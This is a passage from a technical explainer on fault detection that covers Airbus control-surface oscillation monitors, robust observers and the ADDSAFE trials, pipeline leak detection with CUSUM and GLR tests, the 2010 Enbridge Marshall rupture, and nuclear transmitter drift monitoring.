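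For real aircraft, the permitted number of cycles depends on the control surface and the aircraft model, and engineers find it through detailed load simulations (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023, *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft*). *Detection of Oscillatory Actuator Failures in Passenger Airliners* (Els, 2019), a thesis written with Airbus's advice, uses a limit of three cycles at any frequency from 1 to 10 Hz, which allows three seconds at 1 Hz and 0.3 seconds at 10 Hz. Above 10 Hz, the actuator is too slow to follow the signal.

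The oscillation can start in the command current, the position sensors or the circuits that convert their signals. In a "liquid" failure, a sine wave adds to the normal signal, so the surface still follows the pilot's commands while it shakes. In a "solid" failure, the sine wave replaces the signal and the computer loses control of the surface.

Each surface has two actuators, one active and one on standby. After an alarm, the computers switch from one to the other, so a false alarm leaves the surface without a backup. Els gives a typical limit of one false alarm per 100,000 flight hours. Isolating the faulty actuator is simple because each actuator has its own monitor. Keijzer and colleagues show that their detector can't distinguish a fault in the command current from one in the rod sensor, but the computers respond to both by switching actuators.

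### Counting oscillations on the A380

The A380's computers compare each surface with a model of its actuator, a hydraulic piston whose rod turns the surface. Let u be the commanded rod position and p̂ the position in the model. The model first calculates V, the speed the rod would reach without a load, and then corrects it:

V = G(u - p̂), v = V√(ΔP / (ΔP_ref + K_d V²/S))

Here G is a gain, ΔP the hydraulic pressure, ΔP_ref a reference pressure and S the piston area. K_d describes the resistance of the standby actuator, which the moving surface drags along. The computer integrates the speed v to get p̂, converts it to a surface angle and subtracts that from the measured angle to get the residual. Unlike an observer, this model uses only the command, so it doesn't follow the surface when the surface starts to shake.

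To save computing time, Airbus kept the pressure ΔP and the resistance K_d constant and left out the force of the air on the surface. The pressure actually depends on how many actuators are in use, and the resistance changes with the temperature of the fluid. So the residual is not zero even when the actuator is healthy, especially when the surface moves quickly.

The monitor deals with this by counting oscillations. It filters the residual into two frequency bands and counts each time the residual rises above a threshold T or falls below -T, as long as the two kinds of crossing alternate. As Els describes it, the monitor raises an alarm when it counts six crossings within a sliding three-second window. A sine wave larger than T crosses the upper threshold in the first quarter of each cycle and the lower one in the third quarter, so at any frequency the sixth crossing comes before the end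 of the third cycle. If a model error pushes the residual above T and keeps it there, the monitor counts only one crossing.

This reasoning assumes that the samples capture the whole wave. At 40 samples per second, a 10 Hz oscillation has only four samples per cycle. In the worst case, they all miss the peaks and reach only 71 percent of the amplitude, so the amplitude has to be 41 percent larger than T for the oscillation to be counted. Els also found that the band filters could make the monitor miss crossings.

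Els ran simulations without faults and set the thresholds to the lowest values that gave no false alarms. In some of these runs, the command swept from 0 to 10 Hz. Such commands are unlikely in real flight, but Airbus uses them to set its thresholds because they make the healthy residual oscillate. Setting thresholds this way prevents false alarms but also raises the smallest oscillation that the monitor can detect.

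Other ways of evaluating the residual can work better than counting. In Els's simulations, methods that measured the strength of each frequency found smaller oscillations sooner than counting did. Philippe Goupil of Airbus, who developed the counting method, also tried Wald's sequential test, which the F-8 engineers had used. According to Els, the sequential test needed about half as much computing as counting.

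### A more accurate model on the A350

A better model allows a lower threshold. In a recording from a healthy A380 elevator, the residual was often above 0.3 degrees during the first five minutes, when the elevator moved a lot, and once reached about 1 degree. With the threshold at 0.25 degrees, the counter raised several false alarms.

Engineers from Airbus and the University of Bordeaux then applied a nonlinear filter, related to the Kalman filter, to the same recording. The filter also estimates the resistance K_d and the air force at every sample instead of assuming fixed values. This reduced the 1-degree peak to about 0.6 degrees, and the same threshold no longer caused false alarms. Keijzer and colleagues report that a certified nonlinear filter now flies on the Airbus A350, although it may differ from the one in this early trial.

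When the engineers added an oscillation of 0.4 degrees at 5 Hz, the monitor detected it after 0.70 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds with the original model. But 0.4 degrees was about the smallest oscillation it could detect with that threshold, because the filter had also adjusted its estimates to fit part of the oscillation, as the vessel's observer did with the thermometer bias.

### Cancelling a disturbance

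Instead of estimating a disturbance, an unknown-input observer cancels it. The engineer has to know the direction in which the disturbance pushes the state. In the notation of the linear model given earlier, with faults acting only on the state, the system is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + B_f f(k) + B_d d(k), y(k) = Cx(k)

and the observer is

z(k+1) = Fz(k) + TBu(k) + Ky(k), x̂(k) = z(k) + Hy(k), with T = I - HC

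The engineer chooses the matrices so that TA - KC = FT, a condition that also appears in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice in LPV fault detection* (Vanek, Edelmayer and colleagues, 2014). The estimation error then follows

e(k+1) = Fe(k) + TB_f f(k) + TB_d d(k)

If TB_d = 0, the disturbance disappears from the error, however large it is and however it changes. This requires HCB_d = B_d, which has a solution for H exactly when

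rank(CB_d) = rank(B_d)

In other words, each independent disturbance must affect the sensor readings at the next sample, and in its own way. F must also be stable, so that errors from other causes die out.

Suppose the heated vessel gets a jacket with its own thermometer. The vessel's temperature is x₁ and the jacket's is x₂, and a draft d cools only the jacket:

x₁(k+1) = 0.8x₁(k) + 0.1x₂(k) + u(k)

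x₂(k+1) = 0.1x₁(k) + 0.8x₂(k) - d(k)

The residual y₁(k+1) - 0.8y₁(k) - 0.1y₂(k) - u(k) doesn't contain the draft, because the jacket's thermometer reading, y₂, already includes its effect. A dead heater still appears at full size. But damaged insulation on the jacket also acts only on x₂, so the observer cancels it too. The residual does not show any fault in a cancelled direction, because TB_f is also zero. Without the second thermometer, CB_d would be zero and the observer could not cancel the draft.

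Ignoring a disturbance can also hide a fault indirectly, because the filter may have to ignore other combinations of states that the disturbance affects. Vanek and colleagues use a geometric version of the theory to calculate the whole set of combinations the filter must ignore, and they require the fault's direction to lie outside it. They applied this method to an aileron with only one position measurement, so their filter had to use a model of the whole aircraft. For an elevator with three measurements, a model of the actuator was enough.

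Cancellation helps little with oscillatory failures if the actuator model has only one state, the rod position. Errors in the pressure or the air force change the rod's speed, and so does the fault. Cancelling every possible error in the speed would make T zero and leave no residual.

### Limiting what can't be cancelled

When a disturbance can't be cancelled, the engineer can limit its effect on the residual while keeping the response to faults above a minimum. In a linear system, the residual is the sum of two filtered signals, r = G_d d + G_f f. At each frequency ω, G_d amplifies disturbances by at most σ_max(G_d), and G_f amplifies faults by at least σ_min(G_f). The design problem is to find a filter with

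σ_max(G_d(ω)) ≤ γ at every frequency

σ_min(G_f(ω)) ≥ β at the frequencies where faults occur

and to make β/γ as large as possible. The smallest γ that satisfies the first line is the H-infinity norm of G_d, and the largest β in the second is its counterpart for faults, the H-minus index.

These limits also give a threshold. The size of a signal here is the square root of its summed squares. If the disturbance never exceeds size D, the healthy residual stays below γD, so an alarm at γD is never false. A disturbance can hide part of a fault, so the fault's contribution to the residual must be at least 2γD to guarantee an alarm. The smallest fault certain to be detected therefore has size 2γD/β.

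The size of the residual depends strongly on the frequency of the error. With the original vessel and its observer gain of 0.4, a constant thermometer error leaves a residual of 0.2 times its size, whereas an error that oscillates once every four steps leaves 1.2 times its size. Drafts show the opposite pattern, with a residual of twice the draft's size when it is steady and 0.9 times when it oscillates every four steps. Relative to drafts of the same frequency, the oscillating error is therefore about 13 times easier to see than the constant one. If the engineer knows that drafts change slowly, the filter can suppress slow signals and keep fast ones. Oscillatory failures of a control surface are easier to detect for the same reason, except when the pilot or turbulence moves the surface at similar frequencies.

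Engineers express such knowledge through weights, functions that set the importance of each frequency. Choosing them takes many attempts, so Rosa, Fabrizi and Kerr (2017), in *FDI Design and Verification using a High-Fidelity Industrial Airbus Nonlinear Simulator*, used an optimization program to find them. They started from 214 linear models of an Airbus aircraft at different flight conditions. These were accurate enough for designing controllers, but not necessarily for detecting faults. After they improved the models and combined them into one, the combined model still had an average error of 4 to 7 percent in step-response tests, depending on the measurement.

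Vanek and colleagues combined both approaches. Their geometric filter first cancels the disturbance exactly, and an H-infinity filter then estimates the fault from what is left. The first step needs only algebra and makes the optimization problem in the second step smaller, but it doesn't account for errors in the model.

### Two bounds that cross

Keijzer and colleagues designed their detector for a competition that Airbus and Stellenbosch University organized for a control conference in 2020, and won. It doesn't try to cancel errors in the actuator model. It combines them all into one bound. The real speed of the rod is

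dp/dt = v_model + Θ + F

where v_model is the speed the detector calculates from the command and the measured surface angle, Θ is the combined effect of model errors and sensor noise, and F is the effect of the fault. At every sample, the detector calculates a bound θ that |Θ| can't exceed if all the parameters are within their assumed ranges.

For the actuator in the competition, the pressure was assumed to be between 15 and 29 N/mm², nominally 28. When V is 50 mm/s, the nominal values give a rod speed of about 54 mm/s. With the lowest pressure and the highest resistance, the speed is only 39 mm/s, even without any force from the air. θ must therefore be at least 15 mm/s in this case. θ is smaller when the rod moves slowly and larger when the command changes quickly, much like the F100 threshold that rose during transients.

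The detector uses a sliding-mode observer, whose main correction depends only on the sign of the error. With e as the measured rod position minus the estimate, and the settings from the competition, the estimate follows

dp̂/dt = v_model + e + (θ + 0.1)sgn(e)

The last term moves the estimate toward the measurement slightly faster than any permitted model error can move it away. If the sensors were perfect, the error would follow

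de/dt = Θ + F - e - (θ + 0.1)sgn(e)

Without a fault, the error e must therefore move toward zero at a rate between 0.1 + |e| and 2θ + 0.1 + |e|.

The detector can't measure the true error exactly because of noise, so it keeps a lower and an upper bound on it. At each sample, it moves both bounds by the permitted rates of change. It then tightens them using the latest measurement and the largest error a healthy observer can have. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, the detector raises an alarm.

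This example uses θ = 15 mm/s, noise of at most 0.1 mm and 40 samples per second, and ignores the small term e. A fault adds 17.1 mm/s to the rod's speed, and the model happens to be exact. The measured error then grows at 2 mm/s, although a positive error should shrink.

| Time | Measured error | Lower bound on true error | Upper bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 mm | 0 mm | 0.10 mm |
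| 0.025 s | 0.15 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.0975 mm |
| 0.050 s | 0.20 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.095 mm |

At 0.05 seconds, the bounds have crossed. No true error could satisfy all the conditions, so at least one assumption about the healthy actuator must be false.

The proof that there are no false alarms uses the same idea. Suppose the true error lies between the bounds at one sample. If the actuator is healthy and |Θ| stays within θ, the error changes at a permitted rate, so it is still between the bounds after they move. It also lies within the noise limit of the new measurement and within the healthy range, so tightening the bounds can't exclude it. The true error therefore stays between the bounds at the next sample and every later one, so the bounds can't cross and cause a false alarm.

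This resembles the set-membership test on the vessel, which kept only the temperatures that fitted both the model and the readings. Keijzer and colleagues say that, unlike interval observers, their method doesn't need the estimation error to become large.

They also prove that the detector catches every fault that is large enough and lasts long enough. F must exceed 2θ, here 30 mm/s, because a model error can hide up to θ of the fault and the detector must allow for an error of the same size in the other direction. In the example, a model error of -15 mm/s would have made the measured error shrink by 13 mm/s, which is normal for a healthy actuator, so the detector would not have raised an alarm.

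An oscillating fault changes direction every half cycle, so a faster oscillation gives the bounds less time to cross. In simulation, the smallest amplitude the detector reliably caught rose roughly in proportion to frequency. The bounds crossed only near the peaks, so the detector keeps its alarm on after the first crossing until someone inspects the actuator.

### Comparison with the A380 method

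Keijzer and colleagues ran 96,000 simulations with different frequencies, amplitudes and model errors, and their detector gave no false alarms. They tested the A380's counting method in the same way, using its published description.

| | A380 counting method | Sliding-mode detector |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude needed below 3 Hz | similar | similar |
| Amplitude needed above 3 Hz | two to three times as large | smaller |
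| Reliable detection within one cycle | no | yes, for large enough oscillations |

The amplitude that the counting method requires jumps at around 3 Hz, where its two frequency bands meet. The method can't reliably detect anything within one cycle because it has to count several crossings. If the production monitor behaves like the published version, the new detector would let designers plan for smaller oscillations above 3 Hz but change little below that.

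The detector needs 120 simple operations per update, 20 for the observer and 100 for the bounds. At 40 updates per second, that is 4,800 operations per second for each actuator. Keijzer and colleagues consider methods that analyze the frequency spectrum too demanding for flight computers. Els, however, had recommended such a method in an earlier thesis. It updates the spectrum at each sample instead of recalculating it from scratch, and Els found that it needed only a little more computing than the alternatives. Jacobus Engelbrecht of Stellenbosch University supervised the thesis and co-wrote the 2023 paper. That paper compares the new detector only with the counting method.

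### Testing the bound on model error

As with the sugar factory valve, the guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. The 96,000 simulations couldn't test θ, because Keijzer and colleagues drew all the uncertain parameters from the ranges they had used to calculate it. The simulations show that the detector works as proved, but not that real actuators stay within those ranges.

Airbus supplied recordings from three test flights, lasting 63, 22 and 24 minutes, with a healthy actuator and many fast maneuvers. The detector raised no alarm in these 109 minutes. The recordings tested the detector to some extent, because the gap between the bounds, usually about 0.62 mm, shrank to 0.07 mm at one point. Still, 109 minutes without a false alarm are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of one every 36 minutes. To support a limit of one per 100,000 hours in this way, Airbus would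 need about 300,000 hours without a false alarm.

The engineers had also estimated the parameter ranges from extensive flight tests of the same actuator, so the recordings provide little evidence about worn actuators or unusual conditions. Keijzer and colleagues call for more tests in extreme situations.

Suppose the hydraulic pressure drops to 10 N/mm², below the assumed minimum of 15. At V = 50 mm/s, the rod moves at about 32 mm/s, which is 22 mm/s slower than the detector calculates. The observer can correct for only about 15 mm/s, so the bounds soon cross, even though nothing is oscillating. The alarm correctly indicates that the assumed dynamics no longer hold, but the computers would treat it as an oscillatory failure and switch actuators. If the other actuator uses the same hydraulic supply, it will have the same problem.

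The engineers could avoid this alarm by extending the assumed range down to 10 N/mm², but θ would then rise from about 15 to 22 mm/s, and the smallest fault certain to be detected from 30 to 44 mm/s. Choosing θ therefore involves the same trade-off between robustness and detectability as choosing a threshold. Keijzer and colleagues write that their method has no such trade-off, which is true only once θ is fixed.

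### The ADDSAFE trials

ADDSAFE had already tested many robust detection methods under more realistic conditions. From 2009 to 2012, Airbus, the Spanish company Deimos Space and several universities and research centers developed 14 designs for detecting sensor and actuator faults. These included geometric filters, unknown-input observers, H-infinity filters and sliding-mode observers. The faults ranged from oscillations to control surfaces that jammed or moved to their limits.

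Deimos evaluated the designs on a detailed simulation of an airliner. The campaign consisted of 2,200 runs, apparently for each design. There were 1,200 runs without faults, divided equally among six flight situations such as cruise, an abrupt pull-up and a coordinated turn. The other 1,000 contained faults. CORDIS reports these results:

- All designs but one had no false alarms.
- One design missed 0.3 percent of the faults, which the project considered acceptable.
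- Four designs were not clearly within the required detection time.
- Nine of the 14 met all the requirements for false alarms, missed detections and detection time.

Even 1,200 runs without a false alarm are far too few to establish the rate that an airliner needs.

The designs also differed in how much computing they required. Three used between 14 and 22 percent of a flight computer's capacity, which Airbus considered unrealistic. Five used 3 to 7 percent, and five used at most 2 percent. Some had only six settings to adjust and others had more than 40, and the physical meaning of a setting was often unclear.

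Airbus had planned to take two designs to its test benches but chose five. One bench had real actuators, and another combined a real cockpit and flight computers with a simulated aircraft. In the first tests, the designs were not robust enough, and some missed faults in certain configurations. The teams corrected these problems over three rounds of tests, and Airbus paid for a fourth. The later successes are weaker evidence than the first failures because the engineers had adjusted the designs to the benches.

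Some of the problems came from the flight computers rather than the aircraft model. These computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding the coefficients of a complicated filter could make its output diverge, so the engineers had to split such filters into simpler ones. Differences between the design simulator and the validation models had also caused problems before the designs reached the benches.

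At a workshop in Toulouse in October 2012, Airbus demonstrated the designs to engineers, researchers and regulators on its actuator benches and flight simulator. Marcos (2013), in *Report on EU/IEEE-CSS Workshop on Industrial and Academic Experience*, judged the demonstration a success and the designs ready for the last stage before flight tests.

False alarms remained a problem in a follow-up project, RECONFIGURE (2013 to 2016). Its faults included simultaneous failures of all the airspeed or angle-of-attack sensors, so voting among the sensors could not have detected them. The H-infinity design that Rosa and colleagues tested there missed one fault in 2,106 simulated runs, but it raised false alarms in 2 percent of another 2,106 runs without faults.

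## Oil pipelines: slow leaks and the Marshall rupture of 2010

An oil pipeline leak may be so small compared with the flow that it takes hours to show up in the measurements. Oil companies usually have longer to detect a leak than an airliner's flight computers have to detect an oscillating control surface, which must be done in seconds. The usual method, computational pipeline monitoring, compares the amount of oil entering a line with the amount leaving it, allowing for changes in the amount the line holds.

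In July 2010, Line 6B, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, broke near Marshall, Michigan. Its monitoring system raised an alarm within five minutes, but the company did not recognize the leak until 17 hours later. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), gives the fullest account of what happened in the control room. The pipeline runs 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and in 2010 it carried 11.9 million gallons a day, or about 496,000 gallons an hour.

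### Flow in, flow out and the oil in between

The residual is the imbalance

r = Q_in - Q_out - (M_end - M_start)/T

Q_in and Q_out are the average flows over a window of T hours, and M is the line pack, the amount of oil in the line. A leak of 1,000 gallons an hour gives a residual of 1,000.

Nobody can measure the line pack directly, so the software calculates it from pressures, temperatures and the density of the oil. Line 6B holds about 55 million gallons, calculated from its dimensions. Crude oil expands by roughly 0.08 percent per degree Celsius, so if the error in the average temperature changes by a tenth of a degree during the window, the calculated line pack is off by about 4,400 gallons. An error of 10 psi in the average pressure has a similar effect, because pressure compresses the oil and stretches the steel. Gas is far more compressible, so two pipeline trade groups objected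 when a draft federal study suggested that some methods for liquid lines could also work on gas lines (API/AOPL, 2012).

Meters drift too. If one reads 0.1 percent too high, the residual is wrong by about 500 gallons an hour for as long as the drift lasts.

Starting or stopping the pipeline causes larger errors. A pressure change travels through an oil pipeline at roughly a kilometer per second, so it takes about eight minutes to cross Line 6B. Until it arrives, more oil can enter the line than leaves it, even if there is no leak. Enbridge used a real-time transient model, which calculates these pressure waves and compares the expected flows with the meter readings.

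A longer window reduces the effect of line pack errors but not of meter drift. Suppose the line pack calculation can be off by 5,000 gallons in any window and the meters by 500 gallons an hour. Without a leak, the residual over a window of T hours can then reach 5,000/T + 500 gallons an hour.

| Window | Largest healthy residual | Share of the flow | Oil lost in one window at that leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
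| 5 minutes | 60,500 gal/h | 12% | 5,000 gal |
| 20 minutes | 15,500 gal/h | 3% | 5,200 gal |
| 2 hours | 3,000 gal/h | 0.6% | 6,000 gal |
| 24 hours | 700 gal/h | 0.14% | 17,000 gal |

Enbridge's system used the first three of these windows, and a five-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks. An apparent leak of less than 500 gallons an hour could be meter error regardless of the window's length, but a real leak of that size would release up to 12,000 gallons a day.

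### The CUSUM test

An engineer using a fixed window has to decide in advance how far back to look. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, instead uses the data to find when a change most likely began. Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems*, cover both stateless detectors, which test each residual alone, and stateful ones. CUSUM is stateful because it carries a running score from one sample to the next.

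If the residual r is measured in units of its own standard deviation, each sample adds μ(r - μ/2) to the evidence that the mean has shifted from zero to μ, as in the sequential test on the F-8. If the leak began just after sample j, the evidence for it is the sum of these terms from j + 1 to the present. Since the engineer doesn't know j, the test uses the largest sum over all possible starts, including a sum of zero for the case where no leak has begun.

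This maximum is easy to update. If the previous maximum plus the new term is positive, the best starting point stays the same. If it is negative, no past start is better than starting afresh, and the score returns to zero. Dividing everything by μ gives

g(k) = max(0, g(k-1) + r(k) - v), with v = μ/2

and the test raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h.

For a shift of 0.5, v is 0.25. After the leak begins, g rises by 0.25 per sample on average, so it takes about 20 samples to reach h = 5. The statistician David Siegmund found a more accurate approximation. If m is the true mean of the residual, D = m - v and b = h + 1.17, the average wait for an alarm is

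(exp(-2Db) + 2Db - 1) / (2D²)

This gives 17 samples for the leak. With m = 0, it also gives the average time between false alarms. The table compares CUSUM with a simple limit of 3 on each sample.

| Test | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay, shift of 0.5 | Average delay, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample above 3 | 740 samples | 160 samples | 2 samples |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 140 samples | 17 samples | 2 samples |
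| CUSUM, h = 8 | 740 samples | 29 samples | 3 samples |

With h = 5, CUSUM detects the small leak about nine times faster than the simple limit but raises five times as many false alarms. Setting h = 8 makes the comparison fair because the false-alarm rates are then equal, and CUSUM is still more than five times faster. CUSUM has no advantage for a large leak.

At one sample a minute, 740 samples is only 12 hours. To get one false alarm a year, the engineer has to raise h to 21, and the small leak then takes 81 minutes to detect. A single-sample limit with the same false-alarm rate would take about five weeks to detect the same leak.

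### Bias and correlated noise

These figures assume that the healthy residual has a mean of zero and that its samples are independent. A drifting meter violates the first assumption. If it adds a bias of a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, the healthy score no longer tends to fall back to zero, and with h = 21 the false-alarm rate rises from one a year to one every eight hours. With the single-sample limit, false alarms would rise from one a year to about three. CUSUM accumulates small model errors along with small faults, as does the Bayesian update in the F-16's filter bank.

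An engineer can raise v by the largest expected bias, much as Deckert added an error allowance to the F-8's scores. Both changes make small faults harder to detect.

Correlated noise also causes false alarms. If each sample has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as for independent samples. With h = 8, the average wait for a false alarm then falls from 740 samples to fewer than 100. The single-sample limit still flags the same share of healthy samples, but in bursts. Sampling less often reduces the correlation but delays detection.

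### Estimating the size and start of a leak

CUSUM needs an assumed leak size to set v. The generalized likelihood ratio test, or GLR, estimates the size as well as the start. Let S be the sum of the n residuals since a possible start. The evidence for a shift of μ is

μS - nμ²/2

This reaches its maximum, S²/(2n), when μ = S/n, the average residual since that start. The test calculates this score for every possible start and raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

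Suppose the residual averages zero for 10 samples and then 0.5 for 16. Starting at the change gives S = 8, n = 16 and a score of 2. The score is 1.2 with all 26 samples and 1 with only the last eight. The highest score therefore identifies the correct start, and the test estimates the shift at 0.5. Bueno and colleagues simulated a detector of this kind for the F-8, with a failure signature in place of a constant shift.

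As on the F-8, engineers usually limit the search to a recent window. GLR also needs a higher threshold than a test for a leak of known size and start time. It estimates when an imbalance began and how large it is, but engineers need other evidence to find the cause. For example, if a meter suddenly develops a bias, GLR will estimate the size and start time of a leak that doesn't exist.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

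Line 6B ruptured during a planned shutdown. Controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, operated the line through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which displays sensor readings and lets them control pumps and valves remotely. Times in the table are Eastern.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 pm | The pipe breaks 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall pump station. The pressure drops, and the station shuts down automatically | The controller attributes the alarms to the planned shutdown |
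| 6:03 pm | A five-minute imbalance alarm is active | An analyst blames column separation. The alarm clears when the oil stops flowing |
| 9:25 pm | A resident reports a strong smell of gas or crude oil | Firefighters look for a gas leak and find none |
| 26 July, 4:04 am | First restart. Imbalance alarms return, and the pressure leaving Marshall stays at 3 psi or less | Controllers pump for an hour |
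| 7:20 am | Second restart, with more alarms and at most 4 psi | Controllers pump for half an hour |
| 10:16 am | A shift lead asks whether someone should walk the line | A regional manager sees no need and approves another start |
| 11:17 am | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek | Controllers begin closing valves within a minute |

Before the accident, the pressure leaving Marshall had been as high as 486 psi. The NTSB put the spill at 843,444 gallons. Controllers pumped 81 percent of that into the broken line during the two restarts. By mid-2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

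### A leak or an invalid model

Column separation occurs when the pressure falls so low that part of the oil turns to vapor. The software models a pipe full of liquid, so a vapor pocket invalidates its calculation. Enbridge's flowchart for analysts listed the software as unreliable in this condition. But a large rupture also leaves part of the pipe empty, which the software reports as column separation. The procedure therefore gave staff a reason to discount alarms caused by large leaks.

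The model was wrong that night because it still used pressure sensors behind valves that Enbridge had closed at the Niles pump station, upstream of Marshall, to accommodate an inspection tool. Those sensors no longer measured the pressure in the line. The analyst on duty noticed this during the first restart and corrected it at about the time the restart ended. He was right that the model had errors, but those errors didn't rule out a leak.

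Staff had better evidence to tell the two explanations apart. Filling a vapor pocket should bring the pressure back, and one shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes, but after an hour the pressure was still close to zero. The controller said oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while only 71,062 gallons had reached Sarnia. If the line had run at that rate for the whole hour, 82 percent of the oil was missing, enough to fill about 1.7 miles of empty pipe. Enbridge's procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10 percent as a confirmed leak.

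The location also made column separation unlikely, because it usually occurs at high points and the land around Marshall is nearly flat. There had been three such alarms on Line 6B since July 2009, all attributed to conditions elsewhere on the line.

The start time of the imbalance was less helpful. A GLR test would have placed it close to 5:58 pm, when controllers were stopping pumps and had just raised the pressure, so either a rupture or a harmless disturbance from the shutdown could have explained it.

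Restarting the pumps was a form of active diagnosis, because the two explanations implied different pressures. But the test would spill oil if the pipe was broken, and it spilled about 683,000 gallons. Sending someone to look would have been much safer. Even if the chance of a rupture was only 1 in 10,000, the expected cleanup cost, based on the eventual total, was about $77,000, far more than the cost of a trip to Marshall.

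### People and procedures

Almost all alarms in the control room were harmless, so someone who dismissed every one would rarely have been wrong. In 2010, analysts received 1.6 to 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year, and one analyst said that three out of five were due to column separation. API 1130, an industry guideline, warns that too many alarms can make staff complacent and tells them to evaluate each alarm individually.

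The analyst's job was to assess the alarm, and the controller had the authority to stop the line. But the controllers, shift leads and on-call supervisor all deferred to the analyst, who called the alarm false and suggested trying again. The NTSB criticized Enbridge for training controllers individually and never practicing with the whole team. The training simulators showed leaks as changes in pressure but didn't include imbalance alarms.

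Enbridge's procedures also had gaps. They required an emergency response after three "leak triggers", and the pressure drop, the station shutdown and the imbalance alarm at the time of the rupture were three separate triggers. But some of the alarms cleared by themselves, and the procedures didn't explain that imbalance alarms clear when a line stops. Enbridge also had no written handover between shifts, so the person who authorized the first restart didn't know about the previous evening's alarm.

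Enbridge had made the same mistake before. In 1991, another of its lines ruptured in Minnesota and released 1.7 million gallons of oil. Controllers attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument errors, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then introduced a rule that controllers must stop a line if they can't explain an abnormal condition within 10 minutes. At Marshall, a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe. One controller told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit.

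Several people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the controller told a colleague in Sarnia that either the line had drained or it was leaking. The colleague later said he had raised the possibility with the shift leads and the analyst. But the regional manager reasoned that someone would have noticed a rupture and called. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening. Nobody in the control room asked anyone near Marshall, and the NTSB concluded that staff had treated the absence of calls as evidence that the pipe was intact.

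Afterward, Enbridge installed more flow meters, added simulator training and barred supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. This keeps them from suggesting a harmless cause, but it also keeps them from reporting that the model can't rule out a leak, which would have been the most accurate report at Marshall.

### How often the systems find leaks first

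Marshall was an extreme case, but controllers had overlooked leaks before. The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2006) examined 13 accidents between 1992 and 2004, and in 10 of them controllers were slow to recognize the leak. *Pipeline Leak Detection*, from Alaska's environmental regulator (DEC), mentions several cases in which a controller ignored a correct alarm.

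*Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) classified 759 onshore releases from hazardous-liquid pipelines between January 2010 and July 2012 by how companies discovered them. The data came from reports companies filed with the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA.

| | SCADA | Computational monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| System in place | 388 releases | 192 releases |
| System detected the release | 91 | 28 |
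| System was the first to identify it | 49 | 34 |

The last column can't be entirely right, because a system can't be first to identify more releases than it detected. By either figure, computational monitoring found between 15 and 18 percent of the releases on lines known to have it. Thirty-seven percent of the reports didn't state whether the line had such a system.

SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (2012) quotes a *New York Times* article on the same study. The article reported that control rooms identified 17 percent of leaks from hazardous-liquid lines and that the public was more likely to find a leak. The 17 percent may refer only to leaks along pipeline routes, which Shaw and colleagues analyzed separately.

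These low percentages don't show that the systems missed leaks they were designed to find, because companies have to report spills as small as five gallons, an amount that passed through Line 6B in about 0.04 seconds. More than two thirds of the releases stayed on company property, where employees could often see them. A fairer test would compare each leak rate with the smallest leak the system was supposed to detect, but the published totals don't allow this. The largest release along a pipeline route in the data was at Marshall, where the system raised an alarm but an outsider identified the leak first.

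### Later rules and a similar spill

At the time of the accident, federal rules required companies to have some means of detecting leaks that could affect populated or environmentally sensitive areas. If they used computational monitoring, it had to follow API 1130. In 2019, PHMSA extended the requirement for a leak detection system to nearly all hazardous-liquid pipelines, with a deadline of October 2024 for existing lines. The rule doesn't specify the smallest leak a system must detect. A 2022 rule requires companies to close the valves on many new or replaced lines within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. That limit doesn't include the time taken to identify the rupture, which was 17 hours at Marshall.

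A similar but smaller spill occurred in October 2021, when an offshore pipeline near Huntington Beach, California, leaked about 25,000 gallons of oil. US prosecutors said the pipeline's operators had failed to respond properly to eight leak alarms over more than 13 hours. According to the company, the leak detection system had wrongly placed the leak at a platform, where the crew found no oil and concluded that the alarms were false.

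## Nuclear plant transmitters: telling slow drift from model error

Engineers in nuclear plants treat sensor drift as the fault itself, whereas on a pipeline a drifting flow meter can hide a leak or look like one. Pressure transmitters convert pressure into an electrical signal, which plants also use to measure level and flow. The reactor's protection systems rely on these signals. According to AMS, a Tennessee company that sells monitoring services to nuclear plants, American technicians must check the transmitters' calibration by hand at the end of every fuel cycle, usually every 18 to 24 months.

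Most of these checks find nothing wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed AMS's alternative in 2021, and its *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cites data in which only about 10 percent of transmitters needed adjustment. The checks can also cause faults. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* lists damage from pressure surges, trapped air and valves left in the wrong position. A transmitter that drifts soon after a check can stay wrong until the next one.

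### Comparing transmitters with each other

On-line monitoring uses readings that the plant computer already collects. Plants usually have two to four transmitters for each important quantity, so the software averages their readings and subtracts the average from each reading. Technicians then recalibrate only the transmitters that deviate too far from the average.

Suppose one of four transmitters reads 1 percent of its range too high. The average rises by 0.25 percent, so the faulty transmitter deviates from it by 0.75 percent and each healthy one by -0.25 percent. If the limit on deviation is 1 percent, the fault has to reach 1.33 percent before the software flags it, or 2 percent if there are only two transmitters.

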